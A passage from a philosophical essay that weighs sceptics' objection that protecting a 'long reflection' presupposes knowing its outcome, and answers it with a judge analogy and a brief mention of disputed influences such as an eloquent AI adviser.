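Some sceptics go further and doubt that a long reflection makes sense. Its protectors would have to block harmful influences without blocking useful ones, and the sceptics argue that anyone able to tell the two apart would already know enough to calculate where reflection should end. Suppose someone complains that they have too little influence because they dislike posting on social media. If the protectors leave such unfairness in place, the future may depend on who enjoys posting. If they correct every unfairness of this sort, people are more or less acting out a result that the protectors could have worked out in advance,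 as in Yudkowsky's proposal.

The argument proves too much, because a judge can keep bribes and forced confessions out of a trial without knowing whether the defendant is guilty. Similarly, preventing wars, threats and forgery during a long reflection would not require knowing the right theory of ethics. The sceptics have a stronger case about influences whose value is disputed, such as an eloquent AI adviser. But even a regime that could calculate the answer would have to convince people that it had calculated correctly, and if they could not follow the calculation, they would be in the same position as the shielded custodians.
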